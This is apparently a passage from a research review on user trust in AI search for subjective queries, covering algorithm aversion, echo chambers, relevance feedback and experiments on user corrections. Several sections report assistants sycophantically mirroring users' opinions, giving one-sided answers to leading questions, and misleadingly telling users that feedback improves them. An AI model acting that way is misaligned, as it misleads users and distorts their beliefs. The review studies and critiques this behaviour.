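Before LLMs, studies usually found that people trust algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Lehmann and Bos, 2019) found that people both trust and use algorithms less for such tasks. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), which reuses its list of tasks, gives estimating air traffic as an objective example and recommending music as a subjective one. *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), a summary for marketers by Castelo and colleagues, describes an experiment with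 online advertisements. People clicked about equally often on financial advice from a human and from an algorithm, but clicked much less on dating advice when it came from an algorithm.

Trust in algorithms for choosing romantic partners and films also rose when the researchers described these subjective tasks as ones that benefit from measurement. The summary recommends that companies use such descriptions to get customers to use algorithms. But the description didn't make the algorithm any better at choosing partners, so it doesn't help people calibrate their trust.

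Later reviews find the same pattern in a weaker form. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21) that varied by domain and by what researchers called the system. They think the aversion changes quickly and often results from how researchers study it. According to another review, of more than 160 studies, the variation arises because people prefer AI to humans when they think it is more capable and when the task doesn't need personalising (reported in MIT Sloan, 2025). Subjective queries nearly always need personalising, so on this account we would expect people to be wary of AI for those searches.

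Even when people only read about an AI system and don't use it, researchers find that they trust it less for subjective tasks. Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, asked 280 Italians to imagine AI systems for insurance, medicine and personal relationships. Trust was highest for insurance and lowest for relationships. In Bouyzourn and Birch's survey, students likewise trusted ChatGPT more for structured and factual tasks than for open-ended or creative ones.

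The gap tends to disappear once people have actual advice in front of them. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, showed 349 people in the UK five answers to economics questions and asked whether each was correct. The answers were identical, but some people were told that economists had written them, some that AI chatbots had, and the rest were told nothing about the source. On a scale from −5 to 5, answers attributed to economists scored 0.26 points higher than those attributed to AI for subjective questions and 0.12 lower for objective ones, and neither difference was significant. The data are still consistent with a modest preference for humans on subjective questions, of up to about 0.9 points. The subjective questions asked for judgements on policy rather than taste, and an answer counted as "correct" if 70% of academic economists agreed on it.

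In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a donation with a chatbot or another person before deciding. Participants rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but also as more sycophantic. Their donations did not differ from those of people who got no advice. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used an AI agent for five tasks and trusted it most with a recommendation, which involved subjective judgement (3.95, against 3.10 for drafting an email). The researchers attribute this to students being free to ignore a recommendation.

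That explanation fits search well. Users can be relaxed about a list of films without believing that the system understands their taste, because the list doesn't commit them to anything. Some of the trust may also be emotional. After a week of asking chatbots for advice, participants in *Tailored to you* (2026) were more comfortable seeking advice from a chatbot than from friends, acquaintances or experts. The experiments with search answers don't show a simple preference for facts, since people in Ding and colleagues' study trusted answers to political questions more too, and the effect of references in Li and Aral's study varied by topic. None of these studies measured whether the subjective advice suited the people who got it, so they can't show whether people trusted it too much or too little.

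### Search that repeats the asker's opinion

People can trust an answer to a contested query simply because it agrees with their views. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, tested this in two experiments with US participants, who each searched for information on universal health care, sanctuary cities or student debt and then wrote a short essay. In the first experiment, 115 people used ordinary web search, a chatbot built on GPT-4, or the same chatbot with references. All three systems searched the same 47 documents, with roughly equal numbers for and against.

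The researchers subtracted the share of queries that leaned against the participant's existing view from the share that leaned towards it. The result was 1.5 percentage points for web search, 15.0 for the chatbot and 16.2 for the chatbot with references, so references made little difference. Some participants argued with the chatbot. Participants also typed fuller sentences to it, which may explain part of the difference from web search, since a few keywords leave little room for an opinion.

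Afterwards, everyone read two new articles, one on each side of the issue. Chatbot users agreed more strongly with the article on their own side than web searchers did, but the groups did not differ in their stated opinions or their essays.

In the second experiment, Sharma and colleagues made some chatbots favour the participant's view and others oppose it. The neutral group in the figures below is the chatbot users from the first experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign all participants at the same time.

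| | Chatbot agreed | Neutral chatbot | Chatbot disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries leaning towards own view (net) | 42.9% | 15.6% | 12.3% |
| Essay sentences leaning towards own view (net) | 51.7% | 34.8% | 15.6% |
| Perceived bias (low = against the user) | 3.28 | 3.05 | 2.64 |

The last row is the most worrying for calibration. People noticed when a chatbot was biased against them, but those whose chatbot took their side did not rate it as significantly more biased than the neutral one. Users who rely on their own sense of a source's fairness will tend to miss bias in their favor.

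The *DeepTRACE* audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues tested commercial products in August 2025 on 168 debate questions, many of them leading ones such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" GPT-5 gave one-sided answers to 69.7% of them with web search and 54.7% in its "deep research" mode, which runs many searches and writes a long report. Perplexity's ordinary search did so for over 83% and Copilot's research mode for 94.8%. When the auditors put opposite versions of one debate to GPT-5's deep research, it sided with each in turn. These products have since changed. A question that asks why something is so also invites reasons for it, and an assistant that aims to serve the user would supply them. But the user may mistake the answer for a survey of the debate.

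Slant can enter at the search step, because a biased query can bring up documents that match it in meaning but are misleading (*Beyond Semantic Relevance*, 2026). *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) put a wrong hypothesis in the question before LLM agents searched a collection with equal evidence for both sides. Accuracy fell by up to 43.5 percentage points, mostly because the agents gave the wrong answer instead of hedging. One model's searches found far fewer pages contradicting the hypothesis, so citations from those searches would have been real but one-sided. However, the search engine in the test matched words, so some of this effect may have come from repeating the user's wording.

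Assistants mirror users' opinions more often in long conversations. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested 13 assistants on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese. The median rate at which they mirrored the user's view was 50% under direct questions and 79% when the user kept arguing.

The evidence that people's decisions suffer is less clear. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that talking with AI on average brought people's choices closer together, and made them more accurate where there was a right answer. Making the model more sycophantic weakened the convergence but did not reverse it. People also became more confident in their choices. The researchers add that the results may differ for topics tied to identity, such as politics, which are the topics Sharma and colleagues used. On present evidence, an agreeable system seems more likely to make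 people surer of what they already thought than to push them to extremes.

### A matter of taste with facts in it

The participant who wrote that subjective questions need no sources was right about some of them. Someone who wants a nostalgic picture for their wall doesn't need a citation, because they can judge for themselves how it makes them feel. But a museum that wants a nostalgic photograph for an exhibition about the 1970s needs a source to confirm that it was taken then and isn't a recent imitation.

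Many everyday queries are like the museum's. Take "Which Marvel film is best for a seven-year-old on a two-hour train journey?" Which film is best is a matter of taste, but the running time, the age rating and whether one can download the film are matters of fact. Suppose a suggestion has a 70% chance of suiting the child's taste, and each of the three facts has a 90% chance of being right. If these are independent, the chance that the film works out is:

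0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.51

A parent who checks the facts and drops any film that fails raises this to 70% for the remaining films. Sources can't improve the 70%, though they may help the parent interpret it, since a critic's ranking, a fan poll and the studio's own website are different kinds of opinion.

A system can also fail on the facts because users don't know what it offers. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) studied a RAG chatbot for finding live events, where the choice of concert is a matter of taste but whether the catalogue lists it is a fact. Compared with traditional search, chat led people to search fewer categories of event and to ask more often for things the catalogue did not contain. The researchers call this an echo chamber, because people ask for what they believe is there and the results reflect those beliefs. A list of categories beside the chat would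 be a kind of source too, because it would show users what they had not thought to ask for.

Stating a taste can even affect the facts in the answer. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested 14 models on factual questions with a user's opinion attached. The opinions swayed all of them, most of all when the user sounded confident or cited an outside source. Larger models resisted wrong opinions better. A parent who writes "I'm sure this one is under two hours" may get agreement instead of the running time. Asking for the running time separately, without the guess, is safer.

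## Feedback: letting users correct and refine results

A parent who gets a list of film suggestions and then asks for the running time of each is refining the search. Refinement lets users act on a doubt instead of just accepting or rejecting an answer. For abstract and subjective queries, it also gives the system information it cannot get elsewhere, such as which of ten photographs the user finds nostalgic. Its effect on cognitive trust is harder to predict, because people might trust a system more if they can correct it, or less if each correction draws their attention to an error.

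### Which corrections change the next result

Features that companies call "feedback" can do very different things:

| What the user does | What changes |
|---|---|
| Rates an answer, for example with a thumbs-down | Usually nothing for this user. The company collects the rating and may use it to improve later versions |
| Marks results as relevant or irrelevant | The next list, if the system searches again using the marks. Otherwise the marks are only data |
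| Rewords the query | The next list and, in RAG, the next answer |
| Chooses the sources, for example by excluding a website | The next answer, which draws on different documents |
| Edits the answer | The text on the screen. The next answer comes from the same unchanged system |

A user who gives the typhoon answer a thumbs-down and asks again will probably get the same passages and a similar answer. If the company displays the ratings, they become social feedback, which can sway other users even when the figures are random, as they were in Li and Aral's experiment.

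Users can reword a query without any special feature, and this often works, as it did for Froma and colleagues' participants with the flight manual. But people reword a query only if they suspect something is wrong. In Spatharioti and colleagues' first experiment, nobody who received a wrong cargo figure asked again.

Editing an answer corrects only that answer, so a user who has rewritten half of a summary has good reason to trust the finished text more, but not the next summary.

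### How relevance feedback moves a query

Using people's marks to improve a search is called relevance feedback. The best-known method dates from around 1970, when the SMART search system made it popular. Stanford NLP's *The Rocchio (1971) algorithm* gives the formula, which moves the query's vector towards the results that the user liked and away from those the user rejected:

new query = α × original query + β × average of relevant items − γ × average of irrelevant items

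The weights α, β and γ set how much the original query, the documents marked relevant and those marked nonrelevant each count. Reasonable values are 1, 0.75 and 0.15.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a photograph's vector has only two numbers, one for old objects and one for family life. The system converts the query "nostalgia" to (1, 0), so it looks for old objects. The user marks a family snapshot, (0, 1), as relevant and a vintage car, (1, 0), as irrelevant. The new query is:

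1 × (1, 0) + 0.75 × (0, 1) − 0.15 × (1, 0) = (0.85, 0.75)

The system then scores every photograph again by cosine similarity, the sum of products used in ordinary vector search divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The new query has a length of about 1.13 and a photograph at (0.6, 0.8) has a length of 1, so that photograph now scores (0.6 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.75) / 1.13, or about 0.98.

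| Photograph | Vector | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family beside an old car | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Old car with a passenger | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Vintage car, marked irrelevant | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Family snapshot, marked relevant | (0, 1) | 0.00 | 0.66 |

The family beside the car moves from third to first, and nearly all of this comes from the positive mark. If the user had marked only the snapshot, the new query would have been (1, 0.75), and the two unmarked photographs would have scored 0.96 and 0.94. If the user had marked only the vintage car, the query would have become (0.85, 0), which points in the same direction as the original, so the ranking would not have changed. Rejecting a result tells the system what to avoid but not where else to look. According to Stanford NLP, positive feedback is much more valuable than negative feedback,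 and many systems accept only positive marks.

Some users avoid negative marks because they worry that rejecting one result will also push down good ones. They cannot check whether this has happened, because the system does not show them what they have missed. A mistaken positive mark at least brings up bad results that they can see and correct.

The rejected car still scores higher than the approved snapshot, so the user might think the system ignored the marks. If the user marks the same two photographs again and the system starts from the new query, the query becomes (0.70, 1.50), and the snapshot scores 0.91 to the car's 0.42.

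Relevance feedback also has two limits that more marking cannot remove. Users can mark only what the system has shown them, so nobody could have marked the missing typhoon passage while it was off the list. And the new query is still a single vector, so under Weller and colleagues' theorem, no single search can return some combinations of documents, though a user can still collect them over several searches. Stanford NLP says that relevance feedback helps most when people want to find as many relevant documents as possible, partly because they will take the time to review results and search again.

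In a chatbot, users can refine results in a similar way with a follow-up such as "fewer cars, more families" if the system rewrites its query from the conversation, as Degachi and colleagues' chatbot did. The user does not have to mark anything but cannot predict how the system will interpret the message.

### Hidden, visible and editable feedback

Jürgen Koenemann and Nick Belkin tested whether people search better when they can see and change what relevance feedback does. As Koenemann (1996), in *Supporting Interactive Information Retrieval Through Relevance Feedback*, describes it, 64 complete novices searched 75,000 *Wall Street Journal* articles. Each did two 20-minute searches, one of them on a basic system without relevance feedback. The researchers compared four versions:

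- The control version had no relevance feedback.
- In the hidden version, people marked articles as relevant, and the system added words from those articles to the query without showing them.
- The visible version listed the added words.
- The editable version let people change the list.

Modern Information Retrieval's *Studies of User Interaction with Relevance Feedback Systems*, part of a 1999 textbook, reports the results. People found more relevant articles among their top results with relevance feedback than without it. The editable version did significantly better than the control, and the hidden and visible versions fell in between. The number of rounds of searching also differed:

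| Version | Average rounds of searching |
|---|---|
| Control | 8.2 |
| Hidden | 7.7 |
| Visible | 8.8 |
| Editable | 5.8 |

People who could edit the words needed fewer rounds than people who could only see them, but search times did not differ significantly, so they spent about 50% longer on each round. They probably used this time to choose words, which saved them some trial and error. Seeing the words without being able to edit them did not reduce the number of rounds.

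This suggests that transparency is more useful when people can act on it. Participants in Degachi and colleagues' study could see the chatbot's rewritten query but not change it. An interface that let users delete or correct the queries in a "query fan-out" would be closer to Koenemann and Belkin's editable version.

The experiment measured performance and satisfaction, not trust. Everyone preferred relevance feedback to the basic system, and several people said they liked the "lazy" approach of choosing suggested words instead of thinking of their own. Someone can like a feature because it saves effort and still not believe that the system is more competent.

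People may also not use the feature unless asked. In Koenemann's other study, ten experienced searchers turned to relevance feedback mostly after they had tried rewording the query themselves. Laboratory studies have generally found that people say they want such features but use them little, partly because they take time and attention. Modern Information Retrieval also describes a later study of a library catalogue in which letting people choose the words was not successful overall. The researchers blamed a poorly designed interface. Users had also often marked only one document, although the system worked best with several.

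### Using an algorithm because one can adjust it

People can be more willing to rely on a system that makes mistakes when they have some control over it. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues had earlier found that people who saw an algorithm make errors often preferred a human's forecasts, even when they had also seen the algorithm outperform the human. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people would use such an algorithm if they could change its forecasts.

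In one of their studies, 288 people estimated how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a maths test, on a scale of percentiles from bottom to top, using nine facts about each student. A statistical model could make the estimates for them. The researchers told everyone that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants earned up to $5 for accurate estimates, and an average error of 17.5 percentiles paid $2. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four rules:

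- Use all of the model's forecasts unchanged, or none of them.
- Use the model and adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, or do without it.
- Use the model and change any 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount, or do without it.
- See the model's forecasts and use them as much or as little as they liked.

Across the paper's three studies, people were much more likely to choose the model when they could change its forecasts, and their estimates were more accurate as a result. How much they could change the forecasts hardly mattered. People who could adjust them were also more satisfied, more likely to believe that the model was better than they were, and more likely to use it again.

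Accuracy improved because people relied more on a model that was better than their own judgement, not because their adjustments were good. People often make forecasts worse by adjusting them. The 10-percentile limit kept the damage small because nobody following it could make a forecast more than 10 percentiles worse than the model's.

The result is less reassuring for calibration, since being able to adjust the model raised people's opinion of it even though the model was the same. That was harmless here because people tended to rely on the model too little. A similar feature on a poor search system could encourage over-reliance. For example, someone who can polish the wording of a RAG answer may feel responsible for it and accept it, even though it still lacks the most important source.

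The preference also isn't specific to algorithms. In an additional study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use the forecasts of an earlier, non-expert participant if they could modify them. People may simply want a say in the outcome, which is different from judging a system competent.

### Correcting errors in photographs

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) found the opposite effect when people had to correct plain mistakes. The 153 participants saw three rounds of 30 photographs with boxes around the faces that an AI system had supposedly found. The researchers had actually prepared the boxes by hand and put errors in 18 of the 90 photographs. Some boxes surrounded something that was not a face, and some faces had no box.

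All participants judged whether the system had marked each photograph correctly. One group also had to correct the system's errors by deleting boxes or drawing new ones. The researchers told this group that the system would learn from the corrections between rounds, and added a 45-second pause to make this believable. They told the other group that its answers would go to the researchers afterwards.

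The researchers decided in advance whether the system's accuracy would rise from 70% to 90% over the three rounds, fall from 90% to 70%, or stay at 80%. The system did not learn from anyone. After each round, participants estimated how accurate it had been. At the end, they rated their trust with three statements adapted from Madsen and Gregor's scale, such as "The system performs reliably."

People who corrected the errors thought the system less accurate (F(1, 147) = 6.99, p < 0.01) and trusted it less (F(1, 147) = 7.61, p < 0.01). The difference in trust was a little under half a standard deviation and did not depend on whether the system's accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. Participants noticed the changes in accuracy, since those who saw it rise rated the system as having improved more than the others did. But even when the system seemed to respond to corrections, people trusted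 it less than an identical system that nobody had to correct.

Both groups saw the same errors and had to decide whether each photograph was right, so the group that made corrections had no extra evidence against the system. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remembered the errors better because correcting them took longer than agreeing with a correct result. Participants may also have found the work annoying.

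Only the people who made corrections thought the system was learning, so either making corrections or that belief could have caused the fall in trust.

### When the correction is partly a matter of opinion

Six years later, the same researchers ran three experiments in which they tried to separate these causes and tested whether the kind of correction matters (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*).

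The first used the face photographs again, with 107 people and a constant accuracy of 80%. Some people corrected the boxes, and others only said whether the boxes were right. The researchers told some people in each group that the system was learning from them and told the rest that it was not. The data for two of the four combinations came from the 2020 study, so this was not an independent replication.

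The other two experiments used short passages from history and computer science textbooks. A simple classifier guessed each passage's subject and listed the five words that had influenced its guess most. The classifier was real, but it did not learn during the experiment, and its accuracy was again 80%. One group gave no feedback that the system would supposedly use. Another corrected wrong guesses and rated the five words. A third also chose a better list of words. Unlike the subject of a passage, the choice of the five words that best show it is partly a matter of opinion.

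| | Photographs | Passages, online workers | Passages, students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 107 | 144 | 94 |
| Effect of the type of feedback on trust | Not significant | Not significant (p = 0.431) | Not significant (p = 0.226) |
| Effect of the type of feedback on perceived accuracy | Not significant (p = 0.050) | Not significant (p = 0.389) | Not significant (p = 0.422) |
| Perceived accuracy over the three rounds | Fell | Rose | Rose |

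Honeycutt and colleagues conclude that correcting objective errors lowers trust and perceived accuracy, while more subjective feedback does not. Their new experiments support this only weakly. In the photograph experiment, correcting boxes had no significant effect on trust, and its effect on perceived accuracy just missed the usual threshold for significance. The only significant difference was that people who corrected boxes saw a greater decline in the system over time than people who only judged them (F(1, 103) = 3.95, p < 0.05). The evidence for a fall in trust therefore still comes mainly from the 2020 experiment.

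The text experiments may also have missed a real loss of trust. If correcting the classifier had lowered trust as much as correcting the boxes did in 2020, an experiment with 48 people per group, like the one with online workers, would have detected the difference only about 60% of the time, and one with 31 per group, like the one with students, roughly 40%. The photographs and the passages also differed in more than subjectivity. For example, only the classifier showed reasons for its guesses. The researchers acknowledge that they did not vary subjectivity directly.

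Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference in the photograph experiment. However, this was a weak test, because people who had been told the system was learning agreed only mildly that it was using their feedback correctly (4.71 out of 7).

The clearest result in all three experiments was that people thought the face detector got worse over time and the text classifier got better, although neither changed. This happened in every group, including those who gave no feedback. The researchers suggest that seeing obvious errors in the photographs made people increasingly distrust the face detector, while readers of the passages gradually accepted the classifier's reasons. If so, showing reasons can raise trust in a system that is not improving, much as LinkQ's diagram did.

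None of these experiments involved an LLM or a search, but they are still relevant because search includes both kinds of correction. Telling a chatbot that it has a film's running time wrong is like redrawing a box around a face, while telling it that the film is too sad for a seven-year-old is like choosing better words. A subjective query depends on the user's taste or purpose, which the first list could hardly have allowed for. Other research that Honeycutt and colleagues review fits this distinction. Users of a system that recommended academic papers rated the same recommendations as more relevant when they could adjust how the system weighed them, but their higher ratings were not evidence of better recommendations either.

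### Letting users adjust an LLM system

In a bachelor's thesis, *Hands-on Retrieval Insight and Trust in Legal AI*, Koghee (2026) studied a setting closer to LLM search. Ten law students changed the retrieval settings of a RAG system that held a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, trying to get the passage that answered a question to the top of the results.

The system scored each passage by how many keywords it shared with the question and by how similar its meaning was, judged by embeddings. It combined the two in a weighted sum:

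score = (1 − x) × keyword similarity + x × vector similarity

The default value of x was 0.3. Suppose the right passage scores 0.2 on keywords and 0.9 on meaning, while a wrong one scores 0.5 and 0.3. With the default, the wrong passage ranks first, with 0.44 against 0.41. If a student raises x to 0.5, the right passage ranks first, with 0.55 against 0.40. But if another passage scores higher than the right one on both measures, no value of x will put the right one first. The second setting was a minimum score. Raising it removes passages that score below it but never changes the order of the rest.

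Koghee chose questions to show the students different outcomes. The right passage ranked first immediately for one question and only after some adjustment for another. In a demonstration beforehand, the right passage never reached the top. Koghee interviewed the students before and after and asked them to rate their understanding of the system, its accuracy and their trust in it.

| Average rating (1–5) | Before | After | p-value |
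|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 2.47 | 3.50 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy | 2.93 | 2.90 | 0.906 |
| Trust | 2.20 | 2.37 | 0.356 |

The students felt they understood the system better, but their trust did not change significantly. One found the settings confusing and said, "I already had low trust in these systems, and it only got worse." Nine of the ten said the exercise had made them more cautious. The students' willingness to use a RAG system for legal research was the same before and after (3.6), and all said they would check its output first.

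Koghee concludes that the students' trust became better calibrated. The study cannot establish this, because the students never had to decide which outputs to accept, and without those decisions nobody can compare their trust with the system's performance. Some of their extra caution came from the design, since Koghee had shown them a question on which retrieval failed. The study had no comparison group, and one of the three questions about understanding changed between the interviews. The students saw only the retrieved passages, not an answer written from them. At most, the study shows that a short session with the settings can make people feel they understand retrieval without making them trust it more.

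People may prefer corrections that require less technical knowledge. Thu and Kocaballi (2025, *From Prompting to Partnering*) interviewed eight ChatGPT users, then had six of them try a mock-up of an improved version. One feature let users regenerate a single section of an answer instead of the whole text. Participants liked that this saved repetition, but they wanted clearer labels, such as "Regenerate Introduction", and more information about what would change. The task was writing an email, and the mock-up did not generate real answers, so the study shows what participants wanted but did not test whether the feature would help them.

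Such a button would not help users who cannot tell which section to regenerate. In the earlier interviews, a participant who had asked about aerospace engineering said that the answer looked comprehensive, "but I can't evaluate if it's actually accurate".

Belosevic (2025), in *User-Centric Design Paradigms for Trust and Control in Human-LLM-Interactions*, found this gap in many designs. The survey covers 60 papers from January 2022 to August 2025 on trust in LLM systems that give users some control. Thirteen concern writing or creating something with an LLM, and only four concern tools for checking factual accuracy. The designs include a text editor that warns users when an LLM has added new information and helps them check it on the web, systems that show users a plan before carrying it out, and preference profiles that users can edit.

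According to Belosevic, these designs usually let users change superficial features, such as tone, and few studies examine whether users can override the model's assumptions. Many studies of writing tools had small samples. The tools also tend to leave users to find and correct errors without helping them learn how. People sometimes make better decisions with outside references, such as Wikipedia, than with explanations the model has written, a finding in the survey that bears directly on search.

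SoulSeek is a more direct example of refinement in LLM search, because users could reject a match between a post and their conditions before the system wrote its report. But the experiment tested this feature together with social cues and explanations, so it does not show whether the corrections themselves raised trust.

### Better results and better-placed trust

Whether refinement improves the results depends on how often users repair wrong answers and how often they spoil correct ones. Suppose a share p of answers is correct, users repair a share r of the wrong answers, and they spoil a share s of the correct ones. The share of correct answers then changes by:

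(1 − p)r − ps

If a system is right 90% of the time and users repair 30% of its errors, accuracy rises by three percentage points. That gain disappears if users also spoil one in 30 of the correct answers. Refinement does harm more easily when the system is more accurate, which is one reason to limit how much people can change a good forecast. A chatbot may also accept a wrong correction, because users' opinions sway LLMs even on factual questions.

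Choosing better search terms or sources is less risky than overwriting an answer, because the user can compare the new results with the old ones and go back. This may help explain why relevance feedback improved the novices' searches in 1996. The formula also assumes that an answer is either right or wrong. For a subjective query, a user's mark partly defines what counts as a good result, so the user can hardly be wrong about it. A system can still misinterpret the mark, however.

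On contested questions, refinement can make results seem more relevant while making them more one-sided. If someone searching for articles about sanctuary cities marks only those on their own side as relevant, the query moves towards that side and fewer of the next ten articles will challenge their view. Honeycutt and colleagues warn of a similar effect when systems learn from users' past behaviour without asking, since recommendations can narrow without users realising it. Users who mark articles themselves can at least see what they have asked for.

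How correcting results affects trust depends on how many errors users would otherwise notice. In the photograph experiments, the errors were obvious, and the researchers excluded anyone who spotted fewer than 75% of them. Drawing more attention to the errors could easily push people's estimates of accuracy too low. Search users notice far fewer errors. If they notice only a tenth of a system's omissions, correcting results would have to make them notice ten times as many before their estimate of the omission rate reached the true one. A loss of trust that made people too wary of a face detector might therefore bring their trust in a search system closer to its actual accuracy.

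This argument assumes that correcting results leads people to notice more errors, including missing documents. Marking the results in a list does not show users what is missing, but adding a source does if the answer then changes. For example, someone who gives a RAG system a page about where typhoons form and gets a much better answer has learned that the system's own search missed something. To test the assumption, an experiment would need to let people add or remove sources, with errors planted in some results and relevant documents left out of others. It would also need to measure how many wrong answers people accepted and how many correct ones they rejected on questions they had not refined.

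### When the system ignores a correction

Honeycutt and colleagues cite research on human teams in which members trusted a leader more when the leader considered their input, and less when the leader asked for it and then ignored it. They also cite a software study in which users who felt their feedback had made no meaningful difference became more frustrated than if they had been unable to give any.

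The 2020 photograph experiment tested something similar, since some people corrected errors and then watched the system get worse. Honeycutt and colleagues had expected corrections to raise trust if the system then improved and lower it otherwise, but the direction of change made no significant difference to trust. People who saw accuracy rise did agree more that the system was using their corrections properly than those who saw no change (p < 0.05, d = 0.73). People who saw it fall did not differ significantly from either group. The researchers suggest that this last group may have felt they had contributed more because they made the most corrections in the last round.

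No one in these experiments learned that the system had ignored their input, and most had no personal interest in the photographs. People using search are more likely to notice when their input is ignored. Someone who excludes a website and finds it cited in the next answer knows that the instruction failed, and may reasonably doubt whether the system follows other instructions.

Users can also wrongly conclude that a system has ignored their feedback. According to Honeycutt and colleagues, people may expect larger and faster changes than a system can make. In the nostalgia example, the marks moved one photograph from third place to first, but the rejected car still ranked above the approved snapshot. A note such as "Searching for more family photographs" would show the user what the marks had done, and pinning approved photographs to the top would prevent that ranking.

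Such a note has to be true. In the photograph experiments, a 45-second pause and a message about updating were enough to make people lean towards believing that a fixed set of images was learning from them. A chatbot that responds to a thumbs-down with "Thanks, this helps me improve" may give the same impression, although its next answer will come from the same model and documents. An accurate message would tell users that the company has received their rating but that it will not change this conversation. It would also offer a way to search again.
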